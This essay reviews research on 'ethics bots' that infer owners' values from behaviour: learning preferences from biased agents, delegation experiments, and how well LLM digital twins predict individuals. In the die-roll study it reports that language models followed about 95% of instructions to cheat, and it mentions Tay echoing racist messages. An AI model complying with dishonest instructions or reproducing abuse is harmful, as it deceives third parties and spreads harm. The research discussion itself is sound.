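Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built a program that made such assumptions. It allows for false beliefs and for temptation, and estimates them together with the person's preferences. For temptation it uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay:

present value = value ÷ (1 + k × delay).

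If k is 1 and we measure delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same two rewards are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but changes their mind when the day comes.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumes people pursue what they prefer, and treats any mistakes as random, would infer either that she likes doughnuts best or that she acts almost at random. Their program can also infer that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. After three outings on which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it estimated a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café.

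People reason similarly. Participants who were shown Alice's route by Evans and colleagues rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. But they had already seen her choose the café twice, which made it easier to believe that she meant to go there again.

An observer who understands people's mistakes can learn from them. Beth has the same preferences as Alice but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. An observer can infer both her goal and her weakness from this detour, but would learn less from someone who was never tempted and walked straight to the café. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's irrationality produced better estimates of their goals than assuming they were rational.

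Leo may leave the heating on because he forgets to turn it off. *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a method for explaining irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. If Leo forgets, he should leave the heating on more often after an interruption, such as a phone call, than on equally rushed mornings without one. If he wants a warm house, the call should make no difference. The method is still far from practical use, because it assumes that the person and the program both know how the situation works, and its model of memory is probably too simple for real people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, estimating their preferences in a repeated game together with their lapses and their tendency to repeat earlier choices.

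All these methods give wrong answers if their assumptions are wrong. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that assumed people always do what they want would wrongly conclude that this person wants to keep smoking. A program that assumed people smoke because they give in to temptation could also misread a contented smoker. The second mistake might be worse, because the program would treat its owner's repeated choices as lapses and work against those choices.

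### Changing the situation

A device could learn more by varying the circumstances. Leo's thermostat could send him a reminder on half of his rushed mornings. If he usually turned the heating off when reminded but left it on otherwise, forgetting would be the best explanation. This also assumes that Leo didn't turn the heating off only because the reminder made him feel guilty.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that narrowing down the many rewards that fit the same behaviour takes further assumptions or observations in additional environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, the inferred rewards will work in a new environment even when the observer can't determine them completely. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how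 much varied environments can help when the observer doesn't know how the person makes mistakes, because a strange enough planner can fit behaviour in any number of environments.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar limit for a particular kind of bias. They study a person who repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results and misperceives some of them. Suppose a woman enjoys every good meal at a café but also remembers half of the bad ones as good. If μ is the share of meals that are really good, the share that seem good to her is

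μ + 0.5 × (1 − μ).

A café that is good 40% of the time therefore seems to her to be good 70% of the time, and she chooses exactly as an unbiased customer would if the 70% figure were true. An observer who sees only where she eats can't tell the two customers apart, no matter how long they watch.

People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily the surer they already are that an option is good. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this bias by intervening to make the favoured option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased one will keep choosing it. They also calculate how many failures the test needs for a given error rate. The test doesn't detect every bias, since someone who overlooks some good results but notices every bad one reacts to the failures just as an unbiased person would. It is still not known whether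 an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone.

These proofs apply to an observer who can't see the results of people's choices. A thermostat can measure how warm the house is, so it may be able to tell some of these cases apart without intervening. But a car could hardly arrange a series of bad journeys to find out whether its owner was biased, and people who know a machine is learning from them may act differently.

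### Asking the owner

Leo could also tell the thermostat whether he meant to leave the heating on. His answer would show whether he forgot or wanted a warm house sooner than months of records would, and he has little reason to mislead it.

Asking works less well when one answer sounds better than the others. Suppose 80% of the Prius buyers who care mainly about the environment would give that as their reason, along with 30% of the thrifty ones and 70% of those who want to be seen as green. If a buyer gives this answer, the probability that the environment is the main motive rises from 0.38 to 0.50, while thrift falls from 0.31 to 0.15 and wanting to be seen as green rises from 0.31 to 0.35. The answer hardly separates the first motive from the third, whereas the anonymous donation separated them well. But people aren't always so guarded. More than half of the buyers in the 2007 survey volunteered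 that the car made a statement about them, while Sexton and Sexton needed the registrations of about eight million vehicles to estimate a similar motive indirectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own judgements can settle which of their acts are mistakes, because those judgements vary with trivial things such as question order, and people often fail to notice their own biases. People's answers also change when moral questions are repeated, which is another reason for caution. A bot could treat an answer as further evidence and give it more weight when the owner has no reason to flatter themselves.

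A bot also wouldn't need to settle every question about its owner's motives. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on AI systems, examines what an agent might do in new conditions given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain, instead of trying to identify a single true model of the agent. A bot could similarly keep all the plausible explanations of its owner's behaviour, act when they all support the same action, and otherwise ask the owner. For the Prius owner with the cool house, it could turn off the engine at stops without asking, but it should ask before paying more for cleaner fuel.

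## Whether people want their devices to act as they do themselves

Premise 5 of the Etzionis' argument is that owners want their devices to act on the values an ethics bot has correctly inferred from them. Researchers have tested part of this premise with experiments on delegation, which means having a machine or another person decide or act on one's behalf. The experiments compare what people do themselves with what they tell a machine to do. In some, people's instructions are more considerate than their own conduct, and in others they are less honest.

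### Programming the air conditioning

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied the decision of when a car should run its air conditioning, one of those the Etzionis want a bot to make. They ran five computer experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Each experiment used a social dilemma, in which every player gains by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is selfish.

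Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people. When their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half decided at each of ten stops, and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

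This surprised the researchers, who had expected machines to make people more selfish because some earlier research had found that acting through other people did so, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). They think programming makes short-term rewards less noticeable. Someone who decides at the stop thinks about being comfortable now, while someone who decides beforehand is more likely to weigh comfort against the environment.

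Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect remained when participants could reprogram the car during the game. It also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) discusses another study by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine. The result was the same when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the machine itself may not matter much.

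A car that copied how these people drove would therefore have run the air conditioning more often than they would have told it to. But the car was simulated, so the drivers didn't get hot. Real drivers might be more tempted to turn on the air conditioning at the stop, which would widen the gap, or they might reprogram the car once they had been uncomfortable.

### Reporting a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found a change in the other direction. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways:

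- they wrote rules that stated which number to report for each possible roll;
- they chose its training data from three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six;
- they set its goal on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with 75% of those who wrote rules for a program to report them, 50% of those who chose its training data and 15% of those who set it a goal. In a second study, none of the 801 participants had to use the program. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

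Köbis and colleagues use deniability to explain why honesty was low when people instructed the program through training data or goals. People who turn a dial towards profit can earn the same money as people who write "if the die shows 1, report 6", but they don't have to tell the program how to cheat, so they can more easily go on thinking of themselves as honest.

The figure of 15% probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. If the steps were evenly spaced, moving one step away from accuracy would have added only about four cents to the bonus. The main results still held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the dial did encourage cheating.

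Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for written rules. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. In a similar experiment on tax, 695 people wrote instructions for declaring income they had just earned, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines 82.9%. People who read the instructions without knowing which were for machines noticed no difference in honesty.

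So how people give their instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. But machines and people differ greatly in how often they comply. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

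### Delegating in a group

Fernández Domingos and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the group collected 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all. Paying 2 units every round was a fair share, but a player could pay nothing and keep all 40 if the others made up the difference.

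When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they configured a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that delegation encourages cooperation. But with so few groups, an advantage at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if delegation made no difference.

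Reaching the target takes coordination as well as generosity. Of the 48 people who configured a program, 31% had it pay 2 units every round, and 41% had it step in when the others paid too little. Only 8% had it pay nothing. A program that reliably steps in can help the group reach the target, even if its owner hoped that the others would pay.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had configured their program were more willing to delegate again. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments with written instructions, 74% also preferred to do the task themselves in future. This is a more basic problem for premise 5, since people may not want a device to decide for them at all. They might feel differently about a daily chore than about a short game for money.

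### Why the results differ

Distance from temptation could explain the air-conditioning result, while deniability could explain much of the cheating. Programming the car removed some of the temptation to be selfish, but it didn't provide an excuse, because a selfish participant still had to program the car to be selfish.

Neither explanation accounts for the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. The participants had to spell out every lie in advance. Perhaps deciding in advance weakens the feelings people would have when they act. Drivers stopped in a hot car mostly want to be comfortable, so deciding early would make them more considerate. It would make players less honest if what they mostly feel, looking at a die that shows a 2, is reluctance to type a 6, as may be the case.

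Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because it keeps people from giving in to temptation or hitting back when others contribute little. This explanation fits their experiment, in which nobody could change the program once the game began. But it can't fully explain the air-conditioning result, which persisted when participants were free to reprogram the car.

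How people want a device to act also depends on the task. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed programs that were more selfish than people usually are. They also describe a study in which people who delegated the sharing of money to another person tended to pick whoever would give away the least. The designers of an ethics bot therefore can't assume that owners want every device to be somewhat kinder, or somewhat less kind, than they are.

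Even people who keep control may change their behaviour when a machine helps them. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove robotic vehicles remotely in pairs. Automatic braking made the drivers more likely to act altruistically, for example by giving way to each other. A bot that relied on its owner's record from a car without automatic braking could therefore underestimate how considerate the owner would be in a car that had it.

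### From averages to individual owners

In the delegation experiments, average behaviour changes when people delegate to a device, so mean-level consistency fails. People could still keep the same rank relative to one another, with the most considerate drivers also programming their cars to drive the most considerately. A manufacturer could then correct for the average change.

The air-conditioning study gives some indirect support for this. The effect of programming did not depend on how selfish or selfless people considered themselves, as we would expect if everyone shifted by about the same amount. But 96 people are too few to rule out moderate differences, and each of them either drove or programmed, so the study could not compare the same person's decisions in both roles.

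For honesty, we can calculate how well a person's own conduct could predict their instructions at best. Suppose the same people did the die-roll task in every way, at the rates Köbis and colleagues found, and everyone who cheated in person also cheated through the machine. Their order from most to least honest would then be as consistent as possible. The share of honest people who would nevertheless ask the machine to cheat is

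(share honest in person − share honest through the machine) ÷ share honest in person.

| How people instruct the machine | Honest through the machine | People honest in person who ask the machine to cheat | Correlation between honesty in person and through the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | 75% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Choosing training data | 50% | 47% | 0.23 |
| Setting a goal | 15% | 84% | 0.10 |

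These figures are the most favourable possible, because if some people cheated in person but not through the machine, the share in the third column would be higher and the correlation lower. A bot that saw its owner report die rolls honestly would set the dial to accuracy, but at least 84% of such owners would have set it differently. The bot would not necessarily be wrong, since many of those owners might be ashamed of their own setting.

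In their experiments with written instructions, Köbis and colleagues had each participant report for themselves, instruct a machine and instruct a human. The article mainly compares averages. Comparing each person's conduct with their own instructions would directly test whether people instruct devices to act as they do themselves.

### One car for oneself and another for everyone else

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff asked nearly 2,000 people, across six online surveys, what a driverless car should do when it can save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted others to buy them, but they would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers no matter what. They also disapproved of rules that would force cars to minimise deaths. In one of the surveys, 76% thought it more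 moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

People can hold both views without confusion. If an accident will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven, your chance of dying is 10 in 11 when all cars protect their passengers and 1 in 11 when all cars minimise deaths. But your own car's setting affects your survival only when you are inside it, and then you are safer if it protects you. Each person therefore does best if everyone else's car minimises deaths and their own protects them.

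This separates how people think a car should act from how they want a car they ride in to act, which premise 5 treats as the same. A bot could correctly learn that its owner thinks the car should minimise deaths, and the owner could still refuse to ride in a car that did so.

Etzioni and Etzioni cite the survey results as a reason not to let manufacturers follow public opinion, but the results are just as much a problem for a bot that follows one owner. Under their proposal, the bot would decide how wide a margin to leave around pedestrians, though it wouldn't choose between unavoidable deaths. An owner may likewise want other people's cars to keep well away from pedestrians but their own car to save time.

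Later experiments suggest that people are not always so protective of themselves. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants programmed their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians, and most chose the pedestrians. Their choices depended on how likely each side was to be injured. The results may differ partly because of how the question was asked. Although the danger was imaginary in both cases, people may accept a risk in a game that they would refuse when choosing a car to ride in.

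### Behaving differently for a machine that learns

People who install an ethics bot know that it is learning from them, which can change how they act. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which players can reject an unfair split of money. They told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. These participants rejected unfair offers more often than the others, although each rejection cost them money.

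WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. In the first, trainers expected to play against the AI later, so they had a selfish reason to teach it to make fair offers. But the effect also appeared when only other people would face the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had already found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people would give up money to train an AI they would never face themselves.

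A program that ignored this effect would misjudge its trainer. Take an invented example with $10 to split. If a player is willing to accept $2 but nothing less, the method that Blanco and colleagues used to measure envy gives

α = 2 ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.33,

where 8 − 2 is how far the player is behind. If the same player refuses anything below $3 while training an AI, the estimate rises to 3 ÷ (7 − 3), or 0.75. The program would conclude that the player dislikes being behind more than twice as much as they do in ordinary games.

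The trainers' behaviour could still be the better guide to what they want from a machine. Someone may accept an unfair offer because they need the money, but not want an AI to learn that unfair offers are acceptable. If so, an owner's behaviour when they know a bot is watching would be better evidence of how they want devices to act. This argument is weaker if the owner only wants to make a good impression, or expects to profit from what the AI learns.

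A bot could compare old records, such as purchases made before its owner had heard of it, with newer ones, but it would have to avoid mistaking the effect of being studied for a change in values. The comparison may not get easier after training ends, because participants in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues kept rejecting unfair offers more often even after they learned that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

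### Acting against one's own values

Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A woman may believe that she should let other drivers merge but seldom do it when she is in a hurry. A car that copied her driving would have the same failing, even on days when she would have managed to be patient.

We can't say in general that either conduct or instructions show what a person really values. The air-conditioning study might suggest that a device should follow what people decide in advance instead of what they do, but someone who programs the car in spring may underestimate how unpleasant a hot car is in August, so their decision at the stop can be better informed. In the die-roll task, participants' instructions set a lower standard than their own conduct.

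The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires, such as wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt gave most importance to a person's wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

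He illustrated this with three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he feels defeated by a force that isn't really his own. The willing addict is happy with his addiction and would try to renew his desire for the drug if it faded. Frankfurt called the third a "wanton" because he has no view about which of his desires should win.

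A device that copied the behaviour of all three addicts would serve only the willing one well. But it couldn't tell them apart if it recorded only when they took the drug. It would need evidence of how they regard their own desires, such as an application to a clinic, a request that a friend keep their money, or their own account. Some of this evidence is behaviour, so Frankfurt's distinction doesn't rule out an ethics bot. But the bot could learn more from a few attempts to change than from years of ordinary conduct.

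Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If an addict's first-order desires conflict, it isn't obvious why a desire about them should have the authority to settle the matter. People can also have second-order desires they would be better off without. For example, a girl whose friends make fun of studying might wish she didn't want to study. Watson thought the important difference was between what people want and what they judge to be good. On either view, a device needs information about what its owner endorses, and the owner's usual conduct may not show this.

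### From what people do to what they ought to do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object more generally to machines that learn ethics from behaviour, because facts about what people do can't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it replied in kind. Tay had learned accurately from these users, but the fact that people write such messages is no reason for a machine to write them.

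Applied to an ethics bot, the argument would run as follows:

1. This owner usually does a certain thing in a certain situation.
2. A device ought to do what its owner usually does.
3. So this owner's device ought to do the same thing in that situation.

Observation can support the first step but not the second. Kim and colleagues accept that a general premise of this kind makes such an argument valid, but they object that the premise needs a justification, which more facts about behaviour can't provide. A car that observed millions of drivers would learn what is common, and a bot that observes one person similarly learns what is habitual for that person.

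The Etzionis could defend the second step on political grounds, because they present the bot as a way for people to live by their own moral preferences where the law leaves them free. This defence rests on a moral principle, so the Etzionis wouldn't have to derive an "ought" from facts alone. But the principle supports devices that do what their owners decide or endorse, which may not be what the owners usually do.

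This difference matters because people can have unconscious biases. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which people act against their own moral beliefs, often without noticing. Suppose a driver who sincerely believes in treating everyone alike picks up white hitchhikers more often than black ones. A bot that learned this pattern would predict the driver's choices accurately, but the driver would be appalled if the car acted on it. Training the bot on experts instead wouldn't necessarily help, because professional ethicists' judgements are also vulnerable to bias, according to evidence Kim and colleagues cite.

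They propose a hybrid in which ethical principles determine what a machine has to check and observation supplies the facts. One principle is about whether a reason for acting could apply to everyone. Suppose a car's owner often cuts into queues to save time. To apply the principle, the car would check whether cutting in would still save time if every hurried driver did it. It can find that out by studying traffic, but it can't find out that way whether the principle is right. Someone still has to choose the principles, so the Etzionis' objection to building in a moral theory applies to these principles too. A designer might reduce this problem by using a few principles only to limit what a bot may copy, not to decide everything the car does.

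### The Etzionis' replies

Etzioni and Etzioni respond to the worry that a bot will copy bad conduct by arguing that the law already forbids serious harm. A bot may not tell a car to speed past a school, even if its owner would. This gives other people some protection, though the Etzionis admit that society may have drawn the line in the wrong place. It doesn't help owners who fail to live up to their own standards. The law leaves people free to ignore stranded motorists and give nothing to charity, which are among the choices where weakness of will matters most. It probably wouldn't prevent bias in choosing hitchhikers either.

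Owners can also override the bot, as many Nest users did when their thermostat chose a slightly different temperature. This works when owners notice the problem and have time to correct it, but less well for biases, which they often don't notice. If distance from temptation explains the air-conditioning result, an override could even make weakness of will worse, because the button is available when the driver is hot and thinking about comfort.

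The Etzionis' better answer to weakness of will is that devices can hold people to commitments. They compare this to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. A driver prone to road rage could tell the bot in advance to refuse any attempt to take over the car in anger. This also fits Frankfurt's account, since the driver is choosing which desire to act on. But as with the muted horn, the bot gets this instruction from the driver rather than inferring it from past driving.

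Commitments also conflict with the promise that owners can override the bot at any time. Odysseus' plan worked because his sailors ignored his later orders. If the car obeys every override, it can't hold an angry driver to their earlier decision, but if it refuses, the driver isn't protected from a bot that has misjudged them. Owners could choose a compromise in advance, such as a short delay before an override takes effect, but a delay or a muted horn could be dangerous in an emergency, such as when a lorry is reversing towards the driver.

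## How accurately one person's values and choices have been predicted

The Etzionis thought the best way to find out whether ethics bots are possible was to try to build some. Researchers have since tried to predict individuals' survey answers, decisions about money, privacy choices and moral judgements. The accuracy they report can sound impressive even when a program has almost no information about the person.

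### What to compare a prediction with

Suppose a program predicts 70% of someone's answers correctly. To judge that figure, we need to know how well we could do without the program and how consistent the person is. Three comparisons help:

- chance, which is the score that random answers would get;
- an impersonal guess, which gives everyone the most common or the average answer;
- the person's test-retest agreement.

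A program has learned something about the person only if it beats the impersonal guess. We can measure how much it has learned as

share of the gap closed = (program's accuracy − impersonal guess's accuracy) ÷ (test-retest agreement − impersonal guess's accuracy).

Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, because a program that knows someone's usual answers can do slightly better. Many studies divide the program's accuracy by the test-retest agreement. This makes most programs look good, because a guess that isn't tailored to the person also scores high.

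For ratings on a scale, researchers often define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − average error ÷ range of the scale.

In an invented example, three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7.

| | Littering is wrong | Petrol should cost more | Queueing is fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Emil | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Fay | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A program that predicts the same average rating for Dina, Emil and Fay is off by 0.67 points per rating. The scale has a range of 6, so the program's accuracy is 89%. A second program predicts the differences between the three people exactly but is always one point too high, so its accuracy is only 83%, lower than that of the program that doesn't distinguish between them.

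Correlations can mislead too, depending on how researchers calculate them. If they take one person at a time and correlate predictions with ratings across the statements, the average scores 0.84 to 0.98, because it reflects views people share, such as objecting to littering and disliking queues. If they take one statement at a time and correlate across people, the average is useless, because it predicts the same rating for all three. Only the correlation across people shows whether a program can tell one person from another. Even so, the program that is always one point too high gets a perfect correlation of 1.

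### Twins built from interviews

The best-known attempt to model individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, as that person would. They first reported that the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

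A revised version of the study uses a newer language model and leaves out survey questions that overlap with the interview. It also includes an impersonal guess, so we can calculate how much of the gap each method closed.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% | 5% |
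| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer is already 75% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, so the original 85% was less impressive than it sounds. But the interviews clearly helped. Simulated twins given both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time, and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. Twins given only demographics agreed less often with the real person (61%) than with that simulation (75%).

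When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An ethics bot might therefore learn a good deal about its owner's opinions from a 25-minute conversation.

The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money than at predicting their opinions. Participants played five games with real payments, testing traits such as generosity, trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given the interview and survey answers were wrong by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average decision for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People were fairly consistent, with their own decisions two weeks apart differing by only 0.21, but the twins missed how they differed from one another. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at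 stake. For an ethics bot that decides how much to give to charity, predicting these decisions matters more than predicting opinions.

### New questions for the same people

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins predicted people's answers in 16 experiments on judgement and a study of which products they would buy at various prices. Participants' agreement with their own earlier answers was 82% on a retest. The twins' accuracy was 72%, or 88% of that figure, while random answers scored 59%, or 72% of it. Toubia and colleagues did not report how accurate an impersonal guess would be.

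Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test, using 19 further studies of the same people on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation and online privacy. Many of the questions were new, so the language model couldn't have seen their results in training. The table shows how well the twins predicted the answers of 1,784 people, averaged over 164 outcomes.

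| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The model with no personal information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question.

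Peng and colleagues point out that the first interview study reported much higher correlations because it calculated them across questions for each person. The revised study shows how little a high correlation can mean. On a personality test, twins given only demographics correlated at 0.73 with the participants, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average score.

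A real improvement can also barely change accuracy. In one of the 19 studies, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. With the 500 answers, the correlation across people rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. The twins became much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but their predictions were about as far from each person's rating as before, so a device that has to act on its owner's actual level of concern would gain little.

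The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those the model gave without personal data than to those of the real people. The twins' answers expressed more trust in others, more belief that others are fair, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The correlations were lower where one answer was more socially desirable. An ethics bot built this way could attribute to its owner a kindness that comes from the language model. It might also be less accurate for owners with less education and lower incomes, as the twins were.

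### What the twins miss

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared two ways of predicting a person's answers, using a language model or using the average answer of the other participants. The average was more accurate in all four datasets they tested, which included Twin-2K-500 and the 19 studies, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

The twins might have failed because people answer so erratically that nobody could do better. To test this, Ahn and colleagues used the questions that Twin-2K-500 asked twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

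answer = average answer to the question + the person's tendency to answer high or low + the person's own view of this question + noise.

Of the variation in how people departed from the average, 39% was noise, 6% came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and 55% came from people's views of particular questions. The last two are stable differences between people, but the twins explained only about 5% of the total variation, or 9% of the stable part.

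The person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable differences in how people viewed particular questions, while the twins recovered about 10%. Asking an owner one direct question may therefore be more useful than having hundreds of answers about other things.

People could still have general values. Someone who cares about the environment would differ from the average on several related questions, and this method would count each difference as a view on that particular question. A good model could still recognise the pattern. A standard statistical method, which could also learn from other participants' answers, explained 15% of the variation in Twin-2K-500 from the same records. The language model evidently failed to use some of the information in those records, but 15% is still only a quarter of the stable part of the variation.

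The twins did best on questions about which policies people supported. On the other questions, they predicted almost nothing specific to the person. This may help explain why the interview twins did so much better, since the General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and a person's political views tend to be correlated. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others, so the subject can't be the whole explanation. The twins' accuracy may depend more on how closely a new question resembles the information they were built from.

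In the 19 studies, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation than GPT-4.1. Training a model further on people's answers made its predictions vary more like real answers but made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer. Using the records better may help somewhat. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, a paper from August 2026, replaced the full survey with a summary that the program had learned to write for the task. Accuracy in predicting whether people would buy products at given prices rose from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. Random guesses would have been right half the time.

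### When a twin could replace an answer

Researchers hope to use twins to save the cost of asking people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, worked out how good the twins would have to be. Suppose a study has recruited only 90% of the people it needs. Twins can make up for the missing 10% only if their predictions correlate with people's answers at more than

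√(1 − share of people recruited) = √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

Digital twins are AI simulations of individual people. The correlation between their responses and those of the real people must be calculated within each experimental condition, because otherwise it would partly reflect differences between the conditions. In 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. The twins could not replace even the last 10% of participants.

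Twins can still reproduce a group's behaviour quite well. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for the humans and 0.94 for the twins. But the correlation between individuals and their own twins was 0.003. A manufacturer could use such twins to predict how customers in general would react to a new setting, but not to choose the setting for one customer.

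Wang and colleagues also used the twins to predict how Democrats and Republicans see each other, which should have been easier because those views depend directly on a person's party. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22, still well below what a study would need to replace a tenth of its participants with twins.

### Learning from earlier choices

All these twins were built mainly from what people said about themselves, so they only indirectly test the Etzionis' proposal, which relies on behaviour. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that interviews and surveys require collecting data specially for building twins, whereas people produce bank records and location histories anyway. Such records might predict behaviour better than questionnaires because they record what people did, or worse because they leave out people's reasons.

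Programs that decide which personal data to share come closer to the proposal, because they learn from a person's earlier choices and then choose for them. The Etzionis expected privacy preferences to be among the easier to read. They thought most people either guard their privacy closely, give it up for a good enough price or don't care about it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans to imagine that they were training an AI assistant. The assistant's tools, for things like travel, banking and shopping, requested data such as a passport number or a list of favourite films. For each request, participants could always share the data, share it once, refuse once or always refuse. The researchers then predicted the "always share" and "always refuse" decisions with a language model that was given the person's earlier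 choices and suggestions based on people who had chosen similarly.

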